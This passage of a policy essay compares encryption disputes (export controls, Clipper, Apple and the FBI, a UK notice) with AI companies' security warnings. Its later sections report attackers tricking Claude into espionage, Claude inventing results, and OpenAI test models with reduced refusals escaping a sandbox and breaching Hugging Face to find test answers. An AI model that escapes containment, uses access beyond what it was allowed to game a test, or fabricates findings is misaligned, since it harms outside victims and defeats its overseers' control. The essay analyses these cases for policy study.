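The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration published the new terms in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review. For two years, a company could also export products with 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values, if it promised to develop or market products that let governments recover the text. It had to renew this permission every six months by showing progress toward that goal. Even 56-bit keys did not protect users for long. In 1998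 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in under three days.

American companies complained that foreign rivals already sold strong encryption. Ordinary export law had procedures for this objection, since a control does little good if buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. Clinton set those procedures aside for encryption. He declared that facts about foreign products could not be subject to "public disclosure or judicial review" without revealing secrets. This meets the test for full securitization because the president named a threat to the nation, acted on emergency authority, and removed a question of fact from the courts.

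Daniel Bernstein challenged the controls in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program, Snuffle, and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the mathematics. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish either the program or the paper, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein in 1996, and again in 1997 after the Commerce Department took over the controls. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she suspended the second order two weeks later while the government appealed.

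In May 1999 a federal appeals court sided with Bernstein, two to one. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) treated his source code as speech and the export licence requirement as censorship before publication. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once a case reached the president, and no court could review the final decision. Fletcher called the standard "little better than no constraint at all". She based the ruling on the officials' unlimited discretion and did not deny that encryption could help the country's enemies. Bernstein's supporters in court included the National Association of Manufacturers, the American Civil Liberties Union, Human Rights Watch and several prominent cryptographers.

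His victory did not last. The court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and in September 1999 Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew the earlier opinion. In January 2000, before the larger panel had ruled, the government relaxed the rules to let companies sell strong encryption to the mass market without a special licence. Bernstein therefore got most of what he wanted from officials, but his case left no binding appeals ruling.

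### The Clipper chip

While the export rules were still strict, the government tried rewarding companies for using encryption designed by the NSA. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to switch to the NSA's system, and the government agreed to buy a large number of the devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each. In April 1993 the government announced the chip inside them, Clipper. It used a strong cipher with 80-bit keys, and companies could freely export products that contained it.

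Clipper gave the police a way to decrypt calls in five steps:

1. Two callers' devices agreed on a session key, used only for that call.
2. The sending chip encrypted the session key with its own permanent key, added its serial number and a checksum (a short number for detecting errors), and sent the package at the start of the call.
3. The receiving chip tested the package and refused to decrypt the call if the test failed.
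4. Police who intercepted the call opened the package with a master key common to all the chips, and read the serial number.
5. Two government agencies each held one share of that chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority obtained both shares, combined them, and so recovered the session key.

Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the third step. The NSA had given him a card containing a version of the chip and had agreed to let him publish his findings. The receiving chip had no access to the sender's permanent key, so it could check little more than the checksum, which was only 16 bits long and had 65,536 possible values. A user could submit false packages until the chip accepted one, and would then have strong encryption that the police could not undo. The flaw defeated the purpose of the escrow, though it did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers. The *New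 York Times* put the story on its front page in 1994.

The public had objected well before that. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was turning the system into a federal standard, received comments from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all opposed it, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). The Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected 225 of the comments, and most of these repeated its points, so the total overstates how many people reached that view independently. But 15 of the 22 industry organisations objected to the secret cipher, and 19 were concerned that officials had not explained how the escrow system would work.

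NIST answered that independent experts had examined the cipher, and that it had to stay secret because otherwise anyone could build devices that used it without the escrow. Some commenters doubted that criminals would choose a telephone the government could tap. NIST replied that the administration wanted to make such devices widespread and affordable. It was reasonable to hope that criminals would use them if Clipper became the default, because many criminals use whatever telephone is available. But that depended on ordinary customers buying the devices first.

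Security products to which the US government held the keys would have been especially hard to sell abroad. *NIST Comment Deadline*, a 1993 campaign notice, predicted that foreigners would not buy them.

NIST approved the *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that February despite the comments, but nobody had to use it, and AT&T remained the only company to make a full product with it. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the checksum flaw he discovered, because a database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves, and Clipper required an expensive chip when software could encrypt for almost nothing. NIST did not formally withdraw the standard until October 2015.

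The police had warned that uncontrolled encryption would prevent them from getting evidence. According to the federal figures Blaze cites, encryption came up in only six of 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010, and it didn't keep investigators from the evidence in any of the six. Police had learned to get messages from the computers at either end, where the text is readable. But these figures cover only intercepted communications, so they don't settle whether the warning was right. The police faced a different and harder problem when phone makers began encrypting everything stored on a phone.

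### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a very strong case for access to an iPhone that one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used. It had the phone and a warrant to search it, and investigators did not know whether anyone else had taken part in the attack. But the phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, so they could not safely guess.

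On 16 February 2016 prosecutors obtained a court order, without Apple present, that required the company to write software to switch off the phone's protections. Apple asked the court to cancel the order. The prosecutors' argument depended on the claim that they needed Apple's help. In their application, quoted in a commentary held by the Cato Institute, they wrote that "the assistance sought can only be provided by Apple".

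Five weeks later, prosecutors told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way to unlock the phone. The FBI opened it within days and the government dropped its request, so no judge decided whether Apple had to obey. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018), the phone contained only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, which investigators could not have known before opening it.

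Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, came to suspect that some colleagues had wanted the lawsuit more than the data. She called the phone the "poster child" for the FBI's campaign against "going dark", its name for losing access to evidence. Her concerns led to *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The inspectors found no evidence that the FBI had been able to open the phone when its director, James Comey, told Congress that it could not, and they concluded that his testimony was accurate.

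They also found that the FBI had searched poorly for another solution. The head of one FBI technical unit knew of an outside company that was almost 90 per cent finished with a method for opening that kind of phone. He began asking outside companies for help only after a meeting on 11 February, five days before prosecutors went to court. The head of the unit responsible for the phone had not asked any. When the method worked, he asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?", because he was frustrated that the case against Apple could not go on.

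The FBI disputed part of this account, saying that the company had developed the method on its own and without delay. The inspectors replied that this contradicted the testimony of the man who dealt with the company. Either way, the officials' claim of necessity was sincere but wrong, and no outsider could have corrected it, because the missing facts were inside the FBI. A defender of the FBI could argue that it had been lucky, and that police who depend on outside companies to find flaws may have no way into the next phone model.

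### The count of locked phones

Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, based the argument on thousands of phones rather than one. In January 2018, as the ABA Journal reports, he said that the FBI had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the previous financial year, although it had the legal authority to search them. According to WLRN (2018), Wray said this was more than half of the phones the FBI had collected in that time, while Comey had reported 650 for the year before. Someone should have checked the count after it rose twelvefold in a single year.

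In May 2018 the FBI admitted that the figure was wrong, a month after learning of the mistake, according to Fortune (2018). Officials blamed a programming error that led to "significant over-counting" from three databases, according to *FBI overstated encryption problem with cell phones* (2018). They gave no corrected number. The *Washington Post* put the number between 1,000 and 2,000, and EPIC's *FBI Overstated Number of Encrypted Devices it Could Not Access Last Year* (2018) cites a later review that suggested about 1,200.

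The episode is a clear case of threat inflation, because the FBI conceded that the evidence did not support its claim. Nobody has shown that the inflation was deliberate, but the FBI stood to benefit from it. A critic writing for Stanford CIS (2018), a university centre for internet law, argued that the FBI had used inflated numbers to support a request for $21.6 million. Still, about 1,200 phones that police had the right to search but could not open is a substantial problem, and the FBI would have had a respectable argument with the true number.

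### Britain's secret notice

Britain's home secretary can order a company to keep the technical ability to help with warrants. The order, a technical capability notice, does not itself authorise surveillance. But *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that it can require the company to be able to remove encryption it has applied, and that the law forbids the company to reveal that it has received a notice.

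In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service. Apple normally holds keys to its customers' backups and photos and can hand over the data when the law requires. With the setting on, only the customer's devices hold the keys. The notice reportedly covered users around the world. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain and took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases.

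The strongest resistance came from Washington. President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In July 2025 a British official told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". A month later Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. But the British government reportedly issued a new notice that September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the notice applied only to users in Britain. Two senior British officials told the *Financial Times* that the Americans had stopped pressing Britain to withdraw it. Apple brought a second challenge in July 2026.

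Until November 2026 the UK government would neither confirm nor deny that it had given Apple a technical capability notice, and it had tried to keep Apple's first lawsuit secret. On 19 November three judges of the tribunal, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the claim that confirming the notice would harm national security, and confirmed it themselves. British courts normally accept the government's judgement of such risks, but according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief newspapers about the notice, and that confirming it would therefore tell enemies almost nothing new. Keenan and Basri call this the first time a court has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

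A government spokesperson then publicly defended the notice (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The spokesperson said that a judge can authorise police to enter a criminal's home or open a parcel, that "the online world is no different", and that the notice only required Apple to remain able to help the police, as it had for years. This is a serious argument, because Apple cannot hand over evidence protected by Advanced Data Protection, even under a valid warrant. But searching one home does not make other homes less secure, whereas a company that keeps a way into protected accounts has to keep it for every customer it covers.

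The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. As of late November 2026, new users in Britain still could not turn the setting on. Apple says existing users will eventually have to turn it off, but has set no deadline. The government has therefore kept stronger encryption from most British customers, whether or not it has gained a way into any account.

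### Which explanations hold up?

The enabling audience, whose agreement officials needed, is a better starting point for explaining who won than the size of the danger. Prosecutors in the San Bernardino case could point to 14 deaths, a known attacker and a particular phone, but they gave up after five weeks. The officials who defended the export controls spoke of terrorists and foreign armies in general, yet the controls lasted for years.

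| Case | Whose agreement officials needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The president and government departments | In force until 2000 |
| Clipper | Manufacturers and their customers | One company made a full product |
| San Bernardino iPhone | A federal court, with Apple opposing | Withdrawn before a ruling |
| British notice | The home secretary and a judicial commissioner | Setting withdrawn in Britain, worldwide demand dropped |

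Officials did best where they could use an existing power without persuading anyone outside government. But the Clipper chip needed thousands of buyers, who could spend their money on something else.

Industry opposition only partly explains the outcomes, because companies objected in every case and officials often went ahead anyway. It mattered most when a scheme depended on companies to build and sell something. A government can also win over a company by becoming its customer, as AT&T's cooperation over Clipper shows.

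Foreign pressure did more to change policy. In the 1990s it came from rival companies abroad, which could sell products that American companies could not, and the cost of the export rules grew as more business moved online. Clinton's memorandum shows that he had begun to weigh this cost, though he still described encryption as a threat. In the British case, the pressure came from an ally, the United States, which was protecting its own citizens' data. Britain gave up the part of its demand that affected Americans, and Washington reportedly lost interest once the demand covered only people in Britain.

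Independent experts could check only some of the claims. Blaze could test Clipper because the NSA gave him the hardware, but no outsider could search the FBI's offices for a way into Farook's phone or recount the bureau's locked devices. Officials with inside access revealed the errors in those two FBI claims, about two years after the San Bernardino case and months after Wray began using the wrong total. The checks damaged officials' credibility, but there is little sign that they decided any of the four cases.

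Courts have not yet settled the main legal question in any of these cases, but litigation made officials explain themselves and gave opponents time. In Britain, it also ended almost two years of government secrecy.

Weakening encryption threatened users' security in all of these fights, since any way in for the police is a possible way in for someone else. That harm seems to have influenced policy mainly when it fell on people who could put pressure on officials, such as exporters losing sales or customers choosing another product. British users who lost a setting that many had never heard of have had much less effect.

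The outcome therefore seems to depend mostly on whether officials could act without outside agreement and whether the burden fell on people with the power to object. Four cases are too few to establish this. They come from two closely allied countries, and they are not independent, since everyone involved in 2016 knew what had happened to Clipper. The internet's growth would also have put pressure on the export rules regardless of the arguments. And people remember these disputes because they were fierce, so the sample leaves out quieter ones. In 1994, during the argument over Clipper, officials got the outside agreement they needed for another measure when Congress required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap, and authorised $500 million to help cover the cost.

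## How did company announcements about AI hacking become security alarms?

The companies that build AI models have often been the ones to raise the alarm about AI hacking, whereas in the encryption disputes officials usually raised the alarm and companies disputed it. Between November 2025 and December 2026, governments acted on or debated an espionage report, a model that its maker declined to release, and a statement about weaknesses in cryptography. In each case, a company that also sold AI models held most of the evidence.

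### The espionage report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, to spy on companies and governments. The company wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it had detected the campaign in mid-September and, over the next ten days, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

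The attackers chose the targets and tricked the model into treating the work as legitimate security testing. The model then looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data, while people approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention.

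The 80 to 90 per cent figure depends on what one counts. Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. In one worked example, the model ran for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes on the task. In another, the model ran for two to six hours and the person spent five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did about 3 to 5 per cent of the work in these examples, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent of effort that Anthropic gave for the whole campaign. But people also built the software that directed the model, and the campaign could not have happened without it. The estimate suggests that the attackers saved a great deal of labour, but it does not show that the model could have run the campaign alone.

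Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. For example, it produced login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This part of the report is easier to believe than the rest because it made Anthropic's product look unreliable.

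The *Wall Street Journal* covered the report the day it came out. The next day, Fortune (2025) repeated the 80 to 90 per cent figure and Anthropic's statement that human hackers could not have matched the attack's speed. Anthropic corrected the speed that same day. In the summary posted with the report, it had written "thousands of requests per second", but the attack actually made thousands of requests, often several per second.

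On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The letter's twelve footnotes cited only two sources, Anthropic's report and the *Wall Street Journal* story. The chairmen who signed it mentioned the model's invented results but also wrote that the incident "demonstrates" what a state-backed group can now do with American AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) described the campaign as "the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack", omitting Anthropic's qualifier "we believe".

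The language grew stronger at the 17 December hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, described the targets in a written statement as foreign governments and global companies. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, called the campaign the first known AI-powered attack "against our country" and said that China was "engaging in cyber warfare against us right now". Andy Ogles, the Republican chairing the hearing, compared AI to the nuclear arms race and spoke of the "existential threat that China poses". Some of the global companies may well have been American, but Anthropic had described spying, which states routinely do to each other, and five weeks later members of Congress were calling it war.

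Graham said that the United States was in a race against attackers who would "stop at nothing", and asked for government testing of models and better sharing of information about threats. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. He argued that limits on chip sales had held back Chinese models, so the spies had used an American one, which allowed Anthropic to catch them. President Trump had recently agreed to let the chip maker Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China, and Democrats on the panel used the espionage case to attack the decision.

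In *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson (D-MS)* (2025), the committee's senior Democrat also treated Anthropic's report as proof of how quickly AI was changing cybersecurity. But nobody proposed concrete legislation, according to LaCasse in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

### What the researchers missed

Security researchers mostly complained that Anthropic had left out indicators of compromise, technical traces that let others look for the same intruder, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or digital fingerprints of their files. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that, without these traces, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too. One consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10%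 Value". The security firm Volexity had published such traces only a month earlier, when it reported that suspected Chinese hackers were using language models.

Other researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could.

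In 2024 Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, wrote that one of its models could find complex software flaws when given very simple instructions. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the repair in the published example. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. Heelan could check the example because it was public, but nobody outside Anthropic could examine the espionage campaign in the same way.

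Graham told Congress that Anthropic had collected the indicators and shared them with partners, including other AI companies. So the evidence existed, but only organisations Anthropic chose could see it. Investigators sometimes keep such traces private so that attackers don't learn what gave them away. That reason was weaker here because Anthropic had banned the accounts about two months before it published, so the attackers must have known that someone had noticed them.

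Graham also said Anthropic blamed China because the attackers had used a sophisticated hidden network and their targets matched those of earlier Chinese operations. They kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for Chinese national holidays. Working hours are easy to fake, so the case depends mainly on the network evidence, which Anthropic did not publish. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

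The case for Tentler's doubt has weakened. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company network. Eighteen months earlier, models had made almost no progress on it. These tests make Anthropic's account more plausible, but they cannot confirm who the attackers were or how much of the work the model did in September 2025.

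### The model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company warned that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences for "economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe. The warning resembled hypersecuritization because the disaster was still in the future, but Anthropic supported it with existing flaws.

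Anthropic's reason for holding the model back was narrower than the headlines suggested. It worried most that the model could turn flaws into complete, working attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a trusted-access programme for defensive work. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Anthropic promised to report publicly within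 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that it was inviting about 150 more organisations to join the programme. In October it moved the members into one tier of a larger scheme that gives vetted security professionals different levels of access.

Anthropic chose the members itself, and its existing terms ruled out companies controlled from China or Russia. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, writes that independent researchers who earn money by reporting flaws did not get the model either. Mosk also found that large member companies later disclosed many more flaws than excluded ones.

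Financial officials reacted within days. Mosk cites Reuters reports from mid-April that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, had warned the heads of the largest banks about the model. The governor of the Bank of England said the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". US officials may have known more than the public, because Anthropic had already been discussing the model with them.

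Commentators also responded quickly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk that needed urgent action. Podcast host Rob Wiblin released an explainer video a few days after the announcement. When critics called the video alarmist, he said in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that there was about an even chance people had overstated the model's abilities.

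### Testing Mythos

At first, outsiders could check only a few of the flaws. Anthropic described some that software makers had already repaired, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many of the others, it published a hash, a short code computed from the text of a description. Anyone who later sees the description can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. A hash can therefore prove that Anthropic had written the description by April, but not that the flaw was real or serious. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the descriptions, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

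In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an early commentator who did not doubt some of the results but said that it "smells overhyped", because outsiders could not evaluate the model or see how much people had helped it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute was able to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

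They also ran the model through a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that they thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulation was easier than a real attack. The researchers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have triggered security alerts. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Large banks are supposed to be well defended, so the test only partly supported financial officials' alarm.

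Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, which involved an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can handle industrial equipment. A newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder.

An American government test supported the same conclusion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured how far models could get in turning known flaws into working attacks. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model.

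In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence, partly in response to sceptics who had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that no catastrophe had followed its release. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was a real advance, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear, because Glasswing's members had also spent much more on looking for them. The evidence was therefore stronger for the model's ability to exploit flaws, which was Anthropic's main reason for restricting it, than for the thousands of discoveries that made the headlines.

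### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies made their discoveries separately and told the US government before the public. They did not name the affected algorithms or explain how the models found the weaknesses.

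The tone was much calmer than in April. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both still brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

This time the public heard from officials first. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Britain's cyber security agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid, new and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). However, the agency saw no immediate threat.

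The confirmation established that the weaknesses were real but not which systems companies should replace first, so people guessed. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). As the title indicates, the *Financial Times* had reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

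Keeping the algorithms secret protects people who still depend on them, because other researchers would know where to look if the algorithms were named. But it also keeps independent cryptographers from judging how urgent the problem is. A weakness that attackers cannot use today may still matter for messages that a foreign government has already intercepted and stored. At the 2025 hearing, Ogles had warned that America's adversaries were collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later.

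Mathematical claims are easier to verify than an account of an espionage campaign. Once the companies publish their methods, any qualified cryptographer can check them without seeing company records or trusting either company. The harm from secrecy therefore depends mostly on how long it lasts. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, so the companies will have to decide whether to wait for the slowest users before publishing.

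### Did these warnings lead to emergency measures?

The table applies the five-point test to the three announcements and the immediate reaction to them.

| | Espionage report | Mythos Preview | Cryptography statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Spies can automate most of an intrusion | A model can find and exploit flaws in vital software | Some cryptography now in use is weaker than people thought |
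| Referent object | US homeland security | Economies, public safety and national security | Internet security and sensitive government networks |
| Audience | Members of Congress, who agreed but did not vote | Partner companies and financial officials | American and British security agencies |
| Measure | A hearing | Restricted access and warnings to banks | A faster move to new standards |
| Rule bypassed | None | None in April | None known by 5 December |

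None of the three cases was a full securitization when it was announced. The House committee followed its normal procedures, and the legislators who spoke of war did not propose a law. Normal rules also allow a company to decline to sell a product and officials to warn banks about it.

The Mythos announcement still made it easier to treat AI models as an emergency. In June, when Anthropic launched newer models of the same class, the Commerce Department restricted them with export controls. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats that order as a sign that a small group of people was deciding, as a matter of national security, who may use frontier models. By then, Anthropic had spent two months arguing that such a model should be kept from the wrong people. That argument did not imply that the government should decide who could have it, but it made that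 step easier.

The cryptography statement is harder to classify. Mathematicians normally publish their methods, and the companies did not. But security researchers often give a product's makers time to repair a flaw before describing it, so temporary secrecy is also ordinary. It would become exceptional if the government stopped the companies from publishing, or if the companies kept the methods secret long after users had time to switch.

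### Warnings as advertising

A few days after the espionage report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Democratic senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta had an interest too, since it had released leading open-weight models. The espionage campaign had used a closed model, so it was a poor argument for restricting open ones.

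The historian of technology Lee Vinsel had described a related problem in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), where he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises its products. The critic agrees with the company that the technology is hugely powerful, but calls it terrible instead of wonderful. Vinsel's examples included critics of social media who believed platforms could control people's behaviour. The platforms were telling advertisers much the same thing, although the evidence was weak.

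Vinsel's word describes people who repeat a company's claims. It fits the December 2025 hearing quite well, because legislators who wanted to protect the country from AI attacks relied almost entirely on Anthropic's account of the danger. The word doesn't apply to the AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests and published the tests' limitations.

Companies can also advertise through their own warnings. A model that can do the work of a team of hackers can probably do a lot of ordinary programming too. Anthropic argued in the espionage report that the abilities that helped the attackers also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". In the Glasswing announcement, it warned of severe harm and reported that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a range of coding tests. Graham began his written testimony about the misuse of Claude by noting that Anthropic was the fourth most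 valuable private company in the world.

Woodward and Rogoyski connect such announcements to money, since AI companies need enormous investment to train their models and each could lose its lead to a rival. The two think some warnings about dangerous models might count as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old name for scaring customers into buying. These pressures give companies a motive to exaggerate but don't prove that they did.

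AI companies were warning about the dangers of their own models before Mythos. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use it for disinformation. Jack Clark, who defended that decision as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic. According to RUSI's analysis, these companies have long had both real concerns and a wish to impress investors. If so, the question of whether a warning is sincere or commercial will often have no clear answer.

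The disadvantages to Anthropic also count against the advertising theory. The company had to admit that spies had got past its safeguards, and it gave up general sales of its best model. Exclusivity may have made the model more attractive, and free use may have won customers who would pay later, but a company that only wanted publicity had less damaging ways to get it. The checks on Mythos also largely supported Anthropic's claims, and the British government confirmed the cryptographic discovery.

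Saying nothing would have been worse in all three cases. A company that finds spies using its product should warn the victims and others who might be next. The researchers who complained about the espionage report wanted Anthropic to disclose more, and including the missing traces would have made the announcement more useful and harder to dismiss as marketing.

Some evidence, such as unrepaired flaws or the methods behind the cryptographic discovery, cannot be public at first. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large projects like Glasswing. If such a body could also examine confidential evidence, legislators would not have to rely only on a company's own account. The AI Security Institute already did part of that job for Mythos Preview, but it needed access to a model that Anthropic controlled.

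## Was the Hugging Face breach described as a runaway AI or as a failed test?

People described the Hugging Face breach as both a runaway AI and a failed test, sometimes in the same article. The choice mattered because emergency powers seem like the right response to a runaway AI, whereas a badly run test seems to call for inspectors. In the earlier cases, the AI companies had decided when to speak and what to reveal, but in July 2026 the victim, Hugging Face, spoke first.

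### A break-in without a culprit

On 16 July Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, announced a break-in to part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system carried out the attack from start to finish, taking many thousands of actions over a weekend. The system reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several of the company's passwords and digital keys. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

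Hugging Face reported the breach to the police but did not know whose model had carried it out. It thought the attacker might have tricked a commercial model or used an open-weight one. So for five days, the case looked like a person misusing an AI model.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that the models were its own. It had been running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and used models with "reduced cyber refusals". One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face to look for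 the test answers.

OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It published little else at first, and Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July other AI executives were demanding more information. Four days later, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. The models had relayed traffic through one of the four accounts, stored data in another and only read the remaining two. OpenAI also said that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to sell, and that it had restricted access to it.

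### Three accounts of the same break-in

Most people chose an explanation for the breach in the first week. Kate Klonick (2026), a law professor at St. John's University in New York, sorted these explanations into three groups in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*.

Some people were mainly impressed. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!", a surprising reaction from someone whose company had just been breached. In a statement that OpenAI published with its own, Delangue, whose business depends on openly shared models, also said the incident proved that AI safety needed open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender".

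The same ability alarmed others. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, argued that the breach showed the threat from superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Miotti compared the most advanced models to biological weapons and again called for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

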